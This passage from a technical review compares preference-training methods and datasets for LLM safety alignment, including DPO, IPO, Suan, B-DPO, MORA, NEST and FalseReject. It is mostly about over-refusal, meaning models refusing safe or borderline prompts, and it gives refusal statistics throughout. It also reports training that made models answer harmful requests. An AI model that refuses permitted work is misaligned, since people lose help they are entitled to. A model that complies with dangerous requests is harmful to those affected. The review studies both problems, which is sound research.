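If the trained model gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. A model that never writes y₂ and writes y₃ 90% of the time can therefore have zero loss, although the reference model never writes y₃ and nobody has judged that response. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty cannot produce this model, because the penalty is infinite for any response the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues prove that any solution found by fitting a reward model and then running proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some solutions that minimize the DPO loss cannot be found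 this way.

The example shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. A real language model also gives every response at least a tiny probability. To see what training does, Xu and colleagues built an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses and trained small networks on a few of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of some responses missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low.

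They then trained Llama 2 7B on the Safe RLHF data. They labeled the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table shows helpfulness relative to the released Safe RLHF model and the share of responses that a cost model classified as safe. Each DPO row after the first adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
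| DPO, starting from an Alpaca-trained model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| + fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses first | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| + removing pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| + removing pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| PPO, starting from the Alpaca-trained model | 1.69 | 99.5% |

Fine-tuning on the safe responses brought the reference model closer to the data, and both scores rose, as expected from the argument about unseen responses. However, all four DPO rows use the same loss, and changing only the pairs moved safety by 24 points. The most relevant change for a harmlessness stage is the removal of pairs of two safe responses. In this dataset, those pairs were the ones that rewarded a better answer over a worse one, and without them the model became much safer and much less helpful. Xu and colleagues did not count refusals, but refusing more often would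 have this effect.

Over four rounds of DPO, the model wrote new responses and a reward model ranked them. This raised the share of safe responses to 99.9%, but helpfulness stayed near −3. Training on up-to-date responses therefore solved the safety problem but did not make DPO as helpful as PPO.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss can also fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log probability of the preferred responses during training. The lost probability goes to other responses. Displacement is benign if those are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

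DPO can make the preferred reply less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues gave small and mid-sized models a statement and trained them with DPO to prefer one reply over another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, but by step 25 other spellings of "no" had taken nearly all the probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while words including "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

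To choose the next word, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the vector h. Each word in its vocabulary has its own vector W. A word's score is the dot product of h and W, and a higher score makes the word more likely. A DPO step moves h in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected), which raises the score of any word whose vector points the same way.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for how casual the word is. Let "No" be (1, 0.2), "Never" (1.2, −0.6) and "Yes" (−1, 0.4). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, 0.8). Both words are negative, so their negation almost cancels, leaving mostly casualness. A step in this direction teaches the model to avoid "Never" by lowering its score by 0.72, but it also lowers the score of "No" by 0.04 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.52.

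For whole responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the vectors h that the model produces as it processes each response. If S₊ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and S₋ the sum over the rejected one, the score is S₊·S₋ − |S₊|². They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, exactly as predicted. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause, did not predict this drop.

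### DPO can also reduce refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. They took the prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and had each model write two responses to each one. They ranked refusals above non-refusals, and used a reward model to rank the pair when both responses were refusals or neither was. They trained each model for one epoch with DPO at β = 0.1.

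The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Both models already refused most of the requests before training, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training lowered the probability of both refusals, not just the dispreferred one, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

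DPO caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals when it used a different set of responses to the same benchmark, collected from many models and labelled by people. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a fine-tuning term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented it, but produced fewer refusals than filtering did.

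This is strong evidence against blaming the loss alone for over-refusal. The same loss led Lou and colleagues' model to refuse ordinary questions and led these models to comply with dangerous ones. DPO can raise the probability of responses nobody intended, but which ones depends on what the pairs contrast and on which other responses are likely under the model.

Displacement could still contribute to over-refusal. Some PKU-SafeRLHF pairs probably contain two very similar answers, and training on them may lower the probability of both. If the same data have already made a stock refusal likely, that refusal could plausibly gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues did not test this case, and they say it is hard to predict in general which responses will become more likely.

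### A fixed target for the margin

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses the unlimited margin directly. In the form given in *Suan*, its loss on a pair is

( φ − 1/(2κ) )²,

where φ is the combined shift in log probability toward the preferred response, measured from the reference model, and κ is a setting that plays the part of β. The loss is lowest when φ equals the target 1/(2κ). With κ = 0.1 the target is 5. A pair that reaches 5 stops affecting training, and if φ rises to 7, the pair pulls it back. DPO with β = 0.1 still pushes at three quarters of its starting strength when φ is 5.

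IPO keeps its limit even when one response always wins. However, φ is again a difference between two shifts, so a pair can reach its target while both responses become less likely. When Razin and colleagues repeated the one-word experiment with IPO, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B still fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while "Yes" and "Sure" were among the words that became more likely. The probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell less, from 0.91 to 0.66. The IPO loss also has no term for responses outside the pairs.

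### Suan's two loss terms

Suan is a newer method, published in September 2026 by Oleksandr Cherednichenko and Roman Klypa. They argue that training rarely reaches the exact solution from which DPO derives its loss, so the size and direction of each update matter more than the derivation. They therefore designed the updates first and worked back to a loss, which has two terms. The preference term is

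L_P = −log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + τ ),

and the regularization term, added up over both responses in the pair, is

L_R = Σ log cosh( ½ · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ).

The total loss is L_P + β · L_R, and the recommended settings are τ = 1 and β = 0.1.

L_P contains no reference model. It compares the two responses' current probabilities, with an offset of τ in favor of the preferred one, so its effect weakens once the preferred response is clearly more likely. Its weight falls from 0.27 when the two are equally likely to 0.05 when the preferred response is seven times as likely. L_R pulls each response's probability separately back toward its reference value, whether it has risen or fallen, which works against displacement. At β = 0.1, the strength of this pull is at most 0.05. Once the preferred response is more than about seven times as likely, a strong enough drift from the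 reference therefore outweighs the preference term, which limits the margin.

The loss would also rule out the bad solution in Xu and colleagues' example, since L_R becomes infinite when the probability of y₂ falls from 0.5 to zero. This protection is much weaker in a real model, because two responses are a tiny share of everything the model might write, and constraining their probabilities barely restricts the rest.

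Suan skips pairs the model already ranks correctly, but a short refusal can rank above a long answer because of length alone. In the earlier serial-killer example, the stage-one model gave the refusal a log probability of −35 and the full answer −55. DPO starts a harmlessness stage on this pair with a weight of 0.5, but L_P gives it less than a billionth, because the refusal is already e²⁰ times as likely as that exact answer. Yet any one long answer is improbable, even from a model that nearly always answers. Suan may therefore learn very little from pairs that set a short refusal against a long harmful reply, which would reduce over-refusal but also make the model somewhat less safe.

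### Suan against DPO, IPO and SafeDPO

Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on the Alpaca instructions, then trained them for one epoch on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k. They compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a DPO variant that reorders pairs by their safety labels and adds a safety margin. The table averages their results over the eight models. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, that produced an unsafe response. Quality is a judge model's score, from 1 to 5, for responses to 129 AlpacaEval requests.

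| | Fine-tuned only | DPO | IPO | SafeDPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.6% | 4.8% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 4.2% | 25.3% | 7.1% | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 1.9% | 31.7% | 4.0% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Quality | 4.31 | 3.93 | 4.30 | 3.15 | 4.37 |

DPO produced the safest models on HarmBench, but they refused a quarter to a third of the borderline prompts. DPO's refusal rate on OR-Bench ranged from 11.1% on Gemma-2 to 45.4% on Mistral, while Suan's stayed between 3.3% and 5.0%. In one case, the models trained with DPO and SafeDPO refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching, while the Suan model explained it.

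Suan refused fewer borderline prompts than DPO but let through more than twice as many attacks, so the two methods strike different balances between safety and over-refusal. IPO is a more informative comparison because it refused about as many borderline prompts as Suan. It let through more than twice as many attacks, which suggests that a ceiling on the margin is not enough by itself. The exception was Llama-3.1, where IPO had an attack success rate of 9.9% and an OR-Bench refusal rate of 2.5%, compared with 8.2% and 3.6% for Suan. IPO might have done better on the other models with tuning.

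The comparison favours Suan in one respect. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran the other methods with their published default settings, but chose τ for Suan on Llama-3.1 using three of the tests that they also used for the final results. This probably matters little for over-refusal, because Suan's XSTest rate ranged only from 7.0% to 9.1% across five values of τ, while DPO's rate on the same model was 20.2%. Suan also had a drawback on Mistral, where it reduced accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 78.7% to 66.8%, while DPO reduced it to 72.8%.

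The two researchers also varied β on Llama-3.1. DPO's output quality collapsed at β = 0.01, and changing β had no predictable effect on how far DPO or SafeDPO drifted from the reference model. Raising β in Suan steadily brought the model closer to its reference, and Suan did better than DPO and SafeDPO on over-refusal and helpfulness at every value tested. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a larger β alone would fix plain DPO, and it did not fix it for this model.

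That fits poorly with Wachi and colleagues' results, in which helpfulness declined gradually as they lowered β/λ to 0.01. Their models had already been trained for helpfulness, and the learning rates may also have differed, so β may be a reliable control in some set-ups but not in others.

It is also unclear how much of Suan's benefit comes from preventing displacement. The likelihood of preferred responses fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan. However, these likelihood curves are for Gemma-2, the model on which DPO caused the least over-refusal. If displacement were the main cause of over-refusal, it would probably be clearest on Mistral, which refused four times as many OR-Bench prompts.

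### Changing how much each response or pair counts

Two other methods from 2026 keep the margin unlimited and change the weights instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, think that models overfit because they understand one response in a pair better than the other. The researchers measure understanding by how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each token of the response, which they call mutual information (I). Mutual information tended to be higher for the safe response on unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and for the rejected response on safe prompts.

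To test whether the imbalance does harm, they split 20,000 pairs into a more balanced and a less balanced half and trained models on each with ordinary DPO. The less balanced half produced larger margins but less safe models. The Mistral-7B model trained on the more balanced half had small leads of 1.28 points on StrongREJECT, a test with harmful requests, and 4 points on the unsafe prompts of XSTest.

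Their method, balanced DPO (B-DPO), multiplies the two implicit rewards in the loss by separate weights:

w_preferred = 2·I_l^1.5 / ( I_w^1.5 + I_l^1.5 ), w_rejected = 2·I_w^1.5 / ( I_w^1.5 + I_l^1.5 ).

If I is twice as high for a refusal as for the harmful answer, the refusal gets a weight of 0.52 and the harmful answer 1.48. Training then mainly suppresses the harmful answer and promotes the refusal less. Another factor keeps the overall size of the update the same as in DPO.

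Zhao and colleagues measured whether B-DPO made models safer, but not whether it kept them from learning stock refusals too readily, which it seems suited to do. On StrongREJECT, the share of safe responses rose from 84.0% with DPO to 92.0% with B-DPO on Qwen2-7B, from 70.3% to 73.5% on Mistral-7B, and from 78.9% to 85.6% on Vicuna-7B. Scores on school mathematics problems hardly changed. The researchers used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, not the safe ones, so the extra safety may come partly from refusing more. Lowering the harmful answer's probability by more than the refusal's probability rises could also increase displacement.

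Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, train for helpfulness and harmlessness in one stage. They subtract a penalty C from the helpfulness reward of every unsafe response and derive the ideal model's probability ratio between two responses. Any suitable convex function then yields a loss that moves the trained model's ratio toward this ideal. Using a logistic function gives SafeDPO. Before training, they drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe and swap the labels wherever an unsafe response was preferred to a safe one.

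Their preferred function gives a pair the weight

( R^1.2 + R^(−0.2) ) / 4, where R = e^(−(m − C·d)).

Here d is 1 if only the rejected response is unsafe and 0 if both are safe. For two safe responses, the weight starts at 0.5, as in DPO. Nguyen and colleagues chose the function because it emphasizes pairs in which a safe response beats an unsafe one. But the second term grows with the margin. At a margin of 10, the weight is about 1.85, whereas DPO's would be below 0.0001. On pairs with a single label, BSO therefore pushes the margin up harder the larger it already is, so it does not prevent margins from growing without limit.

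On models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, BSO scored higher than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and the share of harmless responses. The best penalty was C = 30. Results got worse at 40 and above, where the researchers describe the model as overly wary of risky responses. They did not run an over-refusal benchmark, and they warn that stronger safety training may cause unwanted refusals.

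### What this implies for a second stage

Most of these experiments use a single stage of safety data. Suan's models had learned from demonstrations but had no earlier preference training to forget. DPO still made them refuse many safe prompts, so over-refusal can occur without forgetting an earlier stage. We can only infer whether Suan or IPO would also preserve a preference for helpfulness. In a second stage, L_R would keep the probabilities of both responses in a pair close to those the helpful model gave them. This ought to help, but only on the harmlessness prompts.

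Replacing the loss is not always necessary, though. Wachi and colleagues avoided a collapse with ordinary DPO in both stages, and SPO avoided one with a loss that has no limit on the margin and no safeguard against displacement.

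## The view that the training data teach the refusals

In PKU-SafeRLHF and similar datasets, most prompts ask for something dangerous and the preferred response is often a refusal. Several research groups think this alone explains over-refusal, whichever loss a developer uses. If the refusal is preferred in every safety pair and no pair includes an answer to a safe request, nothing in the data discourages the model from refusing everything.

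The losses of DPO, SPO, IPO and Suan are computed only on the responses in the preference pairs. If no pair contains the prompt "How do I kill a Python process?", a model that answers it and a model that refuses can have the same loss.

Adding one suitable pair to the harmlessness data changes this. In the earlier three-response example, the safe answer is about 18 times as likely as the refusal after the helpfulness stage, and a spillover of 3 from the harmlessness data makes the two almost equally likely. Suppose the data also include this prompt, with the answer preferred to the refusal 95% of the time. With β at 1, DPO's expected loss on that pair is lowest when the odds of the answer over the refusal are 19 times (0.95/0.05) what they were after the helpfulness stage, or about 350 to 1. Spillover from other prompts could still push the model toward refusing, but that would now raise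 the loss on this pair.

A loss can evidently limit how far refusals spread when the data don't show how to treat safe questions, so the strongest form of the argument, that no loss can help, is wrong in practice. Suan caused far fewer refusals of borderline prompts than DPO did on the same pairs, and SPO prevented refusals on Lou and colleagues' altered pairs. But a loss contains no information about which requests deserve an answer, and the studies below try to put that information into the data.

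### What a purely harmful prompt allows

Huang and colleagues, who compared SPO with MODPO and plain DPO, attribute the refusals to prompts that make only one kind of request. They took harmful prompts from the Safe RLHF data and ordinary ones from HelpSteer2, and had a model write 16, 32 or 64 responses to each. A judge model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the safety classifier Llama Guard marked each response as safe or unsafe. On the harmful prompts, over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses instead of 16 did not raise the highest helpfulness score.

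This result follows partly from the scoring, because the judge must define helpfulness as fulfilling the request and cannot deduct points for dangerous content. A plain refusal therefore scores 1 almost by definition. The share of responses with each score should also stay about the same as the sample grows, because every response comes from the same model. The result still illustrates the researchers' main point that when a prompt asks only for something harmful, no response can be both safe and fully helpful, so pairs built on such prompts cannot contain one.

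They then turned the samples into preference pairs. The preferred response was the safe one with the highest score from a reward model, and the rejected response was the unsafe one with the lowest. If all the responses were safe, the lowest-scoring one was rejected. The table shows the results of training a fine-tuned Llama 3 model on harmlessness and helpfulness in sequence, or on both at once. The harmless rate is the share of safe replies to the openly harmful requests in AdvBench, and the win rate is for ordinary AlpacaEval requests.

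| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Sequential DPO, 16 samples | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Sequential DPO, 32 samples | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| Sequential DPO, 64 samples | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Both at once, 16 samples | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both at once, 32 samples | 99.6% | 53.0% |
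| Both at once, 64 samples | 99.4% | 54.3% |

All three sequential models were less helpful than the starting model, although one of their two training stages was meant to make them helpful. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models learning uninformative refusals. They conclude that more sampling cannot make up for what the prompts lack, and the results of the joint runs support this. The results of the sequential runs are less clear, because the helpfulness win rate fell between 16 and 32 samples but was highest at 64.

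The prompts cannot fully explain the lower win rate either. Joint training used the same kinds of prompts and kept the win rate 8 to 19 points higher than training in stages did, so training in stages caused part of the drop.

### Putting two requests in one prompt

Huang and colleagues' remedy, multi-objective reward assimilation (MORA), rewrites harmful prompts to include something a good response can help with. It starts with harmful prompts on which the model's average helpfulness score is below 3.5. A language model combines each one with a randomly chosen ordinary request and writes four versions. Each version should read like a message a real user might post, for example by adding the second request after a casual "by the way", and must not use role-play or other familiar tricks for getting around safety training. The order of the two requests varies so that a model cannot learn that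 the harmful one always comes last.

The model in training then writes eight responses to each version. Llama Guard classifies them, and a reward model scores them. MORA discards any version whose eight responses are all safe or all unsafe, and of the remaining versions it keeps the one with the largest gap

M = (highest reward among safe responses) − (lowest reward among unsafe responses).

The two responses that define the gap become the preference pair.

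Suppose a user asks for help with a spreadsheet formula and for a way to read a colleague's private messages. One response gives the formula and declines the other request, with a reward of 8. Another refuses both requests, with a reward of 2. Two unsafe responses help with both, one well (5) and one badly (−3). MORA pairs the first response, as preferred, with the last, as rejected, for a reward gap of 11. The blanket refusal isn't in the pair, so training never penalizes it directly. The benefit has to come from the preferred response, which includes a useful answer where the one in an ordinary safety pair would often be a refusal.

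The main experiment trained models for three preferences in sequence, using 5,856 combined prompts instead of the purely harmful ones. Each cell in the table gives the scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. RSDPO also changes the training data, by choosing the pair of sampled responses with the largest reward gap. OrthAlign, the strongest competing method on average, restricts how each training stage can change the weights.

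| Model and data | Plain DPO | RSDPO | OrthAlign | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 / 70.9 / 67.0 | 80.6 / 71.9 / 63.9 | 87.3 / 71.6 / 66.6 | 99.7 / 76.6 / 72.5 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 / 72.9 / 66.5 | 75.6 / 70.8 / 63.4 | 91.3 / 68.8 / 67.7 | 99.9 / 72.5 / 71.0 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1 / 72.9 / 66.6 | 71.9 / 73.2 / 63.3 | 78.0 / 75.5 / 65.3 | 99.2 / 82.0 / 69.4 |
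| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 66.3 / 69.0 / 64.4 | 88.1 / 67.1 / 65.3 | 90.0 / 82.1 / 66.0 |

MORA averaged between 79.4 and 83.5 over the three scores, while three methods that merge separately trained models averaged between 55.7 and 70.1. When Huang and colleagues trained for harmlessness and helpfulness at once, MORA scored 96.5% on harmlessness and 79.1% on helpfulness, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for DPO on the mixed data.

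The combined prompts may explain little of MORA's lead in harmlessness. MORA's pairs came from the model's own responses and had passed the same version of Llama Guard that graded the final test, while the competing methods used response data from earlier projects. Huang and colleagues' own sequential DPO runs, which used sampled responses but no combined prompts, also had harmless rates of 97.5% or more. The gain in helpfulness is better evidence for MORA, since those runs had lost so much helpfulness.

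Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers trained a model for helpfulness, then for harmlessness on 10,000 ordinary safety pairs plus between 0 and 5,000 MORA pairs, using the same loss throughout. With MORA pairs added, the harmless rate stayed above 97%, and the helpfulness win rate rose steadily to as much as 73%. They did not try adding 5,000 ordinary helpfulness pairs instead, so any helpful content in the second stage might have had much the same effect.

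MORA's prompts also differ from borderline ones because they contain a truly harmful request, and the model learns to answer the safe part. The evaluation used only ordinary and openly harmful requests, so it is unknown whether this training makes the model more willing to answer borderline ones, such as how to kill a Python process.

### Cues that harmful and safe prompts share

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines which harmless parts of a harmful prompt a model learns to associate with refusal. One example prompt asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also links the refusal to the phrase "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues call these harmless elements refusal triggers.

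To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and securely. They then had GPT-4o answer the new prompt to check that the prompt was safe. They also made three looser versions of each trigger.

The training loss was a weighted sum,

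L = w · (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − w) · (loss on safe prompts with answers).

Setting w to 1 removes all the safe prompts, so it tests the argument about missing examples most directly. The table gives refusal rates for a Llama 3 model that started without safety training.

| Safe test prompt | Before training | w = 1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
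| Trigger, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Trigger with a detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosely related prompt | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With no safe examples, the model refused nearly every prompt that was even loosely related to its training prompts. When safe examples were included, it refused less often as the test prompts became less similar to the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern inside a Llama 2 model. The ordinary queries it refused had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the ordinary queries it answered did. Their result is only a correlation, but the first result comes from prompts whose similarity the researchers controlled.

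If closeness to harmful prompts causes the refusals, safe training examples should work best when they are just as close to those prompts. Xue and colleagues therefore compared about 22,000 general Alpaca instructions with 248 safe examples built from the triggers, using the same fine-tuning method. The results for Llama 3 follow.

| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
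|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday queries refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Borderline prompts refused (OR-Bench, hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Successful harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A set of matched examples about 90 times smaller than Alpaca prevented far more refusals but also led to somewhat more harmful answers. On a Qwen 2.5 model, the refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts was 99.6% with Alpaca and 51.6% with the matched examples. With reinforcement learning, the refusal rate fell by a similar amount, from 98.5% to 57.1%, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

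The comparison probably makes the matched examples look better than they are. A model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse 96% of school maths problems, and models trained on a similar mix in other studies refused far fewer. The researchers also counted refusals by keyword. All five refusal rates they measured on this Llama 3 model were higher than before safety training, although they write that their data bring refusals below the original level.

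### Who writes the refusal

The preferred response to a harmful prompt matters as well as the prompt. *Refuse without Refusal* isolates the effect of the response by changing only the form of the replies to 256 harmful prompts, while keeping those prompts, 1,024 ordinary instructions and all training settings the same. A typical reply starts with a stock refusal and then gives reasons. One version removed the stock refusal, another removed the reasons, and a third made the reasons name the specific act. The table shows how often two fine-tuned models answered the safe prompts in XSTest and the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct.

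| Reply to harmful prompts in training | Safe prompts answered, Llama-3.1 / Mistral | Harmful prompts answered, Llama-3.1 / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reasons | 39% / 49% | 2% / 0% |
| Refusal only | 48% / 56% | 2% / 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% / 75% | 6% / 6% |
| Reasons that name the act | 80% / 83% | 5% / 8% |

Removing the refusal sentence led the Llama model to answer nearly twice as many safe prompts and a few more harmful ones. The sentence's meaning was only part of the problem, because any fixed opening seems to give the model an easy pattern to associate with alarming words. When every reply that gave reasons began with "Thank you for asking!", the share of safe prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%. Using fifteen different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%.

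The researchers tested that attachment directly by adding the refusal sentence only to replies whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of safe prompts containing it, down from 88%, while its answers to safe prompts about drugs or stealing were unaffected. The effect was not entirely specific to the chosen word, because the share of safe prompts about money that the model answered also fell, from 60% to 42%. Each percentage is based on only 50 prompts.

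All of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the nearest evidence is the *Index SLM Technical Report*, published in July 2026 by the video company Bilibili. Its engineers tried two kinds of preferred response in the safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model: refusals from a human-written collection and refusals the model itself wrote when instructed to refuse. Only the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate, and they also made the model forget other abilities.

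The engineers blame the low probability that the model gave to the human-written refusals, but they give no refusal rates, and their example pair suggests another explanation. When the user asks how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologizes and invites another question, while the model's own refusal talks about viruses. The two kinds of refusal therefore differ in how specific they are as well as in who wrote them.

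Zhang and colleagues, whose November 2026 work on fixed refusal strings came up earlier, also choose preferred responses from what the model would naturally write. Their method, naturalness-enhanced safety targets (NEST), samples 50 responses to each prompt and gives each a helpfulness reward r and a harm cost c, which is negative for safe responses. The preferred response is the safe one with the lowest product r · c. For example, a redirection with r = 4 and c = −6 scores −24, so it beats a curt refusal with r = 1 and c = −10, which scores −10. A refusal unhelpful enough to have a negative r gets a positive product and ranks last.

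Compared with DPO on the dataset's original pairs, NEST lowered the share of harmful replies from 66.3% to 58.1% on an Alpaca model and from 7.6% to 3.5% on Vicuna. On Mistral, the share was close to zero with either set. After further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, all three NEST models remained 2 to 4 points safer than those trained on the original pairs.

Replacing fixed refusals with natural replies did not reduce over-refusal. In the supervised version of the experiment, the model refused 9.2% of safe XSTest prompts after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on natural replies. This seems to conflict with *Refuse without Refusal*, but that study used four ordinary examples for every harmful one, while Zhang and colleagues used nine, and their fixed refusals had caused little over-refusal to begin with. Natural replies may matter most when ordinary examples are scarce.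 If so, they should help in a harmlessness stage that has almost none.

### Borderline prompts as training data

Developers can also train on borderline prompts. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides about 15,000 training examples in 44 categories. One language model writes a prompt that looks dangerous but is harmless, and another tries to judge whether it is really unsafe. The dataset includes the prompt only if at least one model from a test group refuses it and a final check confirms that it is harmless. The training responses explain which readings of the prompt are safe, answer those, and warn about the others.

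The researchers added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones and fine-tuned several models. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts that received a useful reply rose from 44.6% to 64.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.3% to 77.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. On the dataset's own test prompts, both models exceeded 98%, up from 57.4% and 65.5% respectively. The larger gain on these prompts suggests that the models partly learned one generator's style. Safety scores stayed level or improved slightly.

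The metric may overstate these results. It counts a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmful and safe prompts, so a model that gave such an answer to everything would score 100% on both. The training responses are cautious partial answers. This also helps explain why adding only harmless prompts raised the safety scores of models that had trained only on reasoning problems. Llama-3-8B trained that way handled 17% of AdvBench's harmful requests safely, and it handled all of them safely after training with 1,300 *FalseReject* examples.

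Editing harmful prompts is an easier way to get borderline ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with labelled blanks. If the blank is for a substance, filling it with a drug gives a harmful prompt, while filling it with soap might give a safe one that is otherwise identical. This produced about 207,000 safe prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts, alongside the harmful ones. They report that training on the data reduced over-refusal and made models more resistant to attack.

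Human raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but with only 65% of the safe ones. They often thought that a softened or fictional version of a prompt was still harmful. Training a model to answer every prompt labeled safe would therefore teach it to answer some that many people would want it to decline. Neuwinger and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the safe prompts as ones where a good answer must still withhold some details, but the raters doubted far more than a tenth.

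### What happens when an answer beats a refusal

None of these datasets shows the effect of preference pairs in which an answer is preferred to a refusal. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested such pairs in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They first fine-tuned five models on translated harmful prompts. When the data contained only refusals, three of the models refused more than 80% of safe prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did within 30. With safe examples mixed in, the models refused 14% to 23% of safe prompts and about 90% to 93% of harmful ones.

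They then ran DPO on 10,000 harmful pairs, in which the preferred response was a refusal, and 10,000 safe pairs, in which the preferred response was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a refusal. Four models have directly comparable results.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, before → after DPO | Harmful prompts refused, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
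| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

If models refuse safe prompts only because no training pair favors answering, adding safe pairs should have reduced these refusals in every model. The Qwen models refused fewer safe prompts, but ALLaM barely changed and Llama refused many more. The test had more than 10,000 safe prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain these changes. The safe pairs came from a general Arabic collection and did not resemble the harmful prompts, so the models may not have applied the preference for answering to the sensitive questions in the test. Xue and colleagues' results suggest the same. Safe pairs that resembled the harmful prompts might have worked better, but Zbib and colleagues did not test them.

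### The trade-off that remains

Critics of the data view reply that better data only move a model along the same trade-off between refusing too much and too little. The DPO results on the Arabic models are consistent with this, since none of the four models improved on both measures. The earlier fine-tuning on mixed data is evidence against it, because two of the five models, ALLaM and Fanar, then refused fewer safe prompts and more harmful ones than they had originally. Fanar's refusals of safe prompts fell from 28.8% to 14.0%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose from 74.7% to 90.0%. However, raising the target for harmful prompts refused from 90% to 95% meant refusing another 8 to 23% of safe prompts, and one of the five models did not reach 95% at any tested setting.

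Xue and colleagues found a trade-off in their method between answering everyday queries and blocking harmful requests. When they built the safe examples from triggers with one detail removed, refusals of everyday queries rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while successful harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Safe examples that closely resemble harmful prompts teach the model to answer prompts with similar wording, which reduces refusals but also lets some harmful requests succeed.

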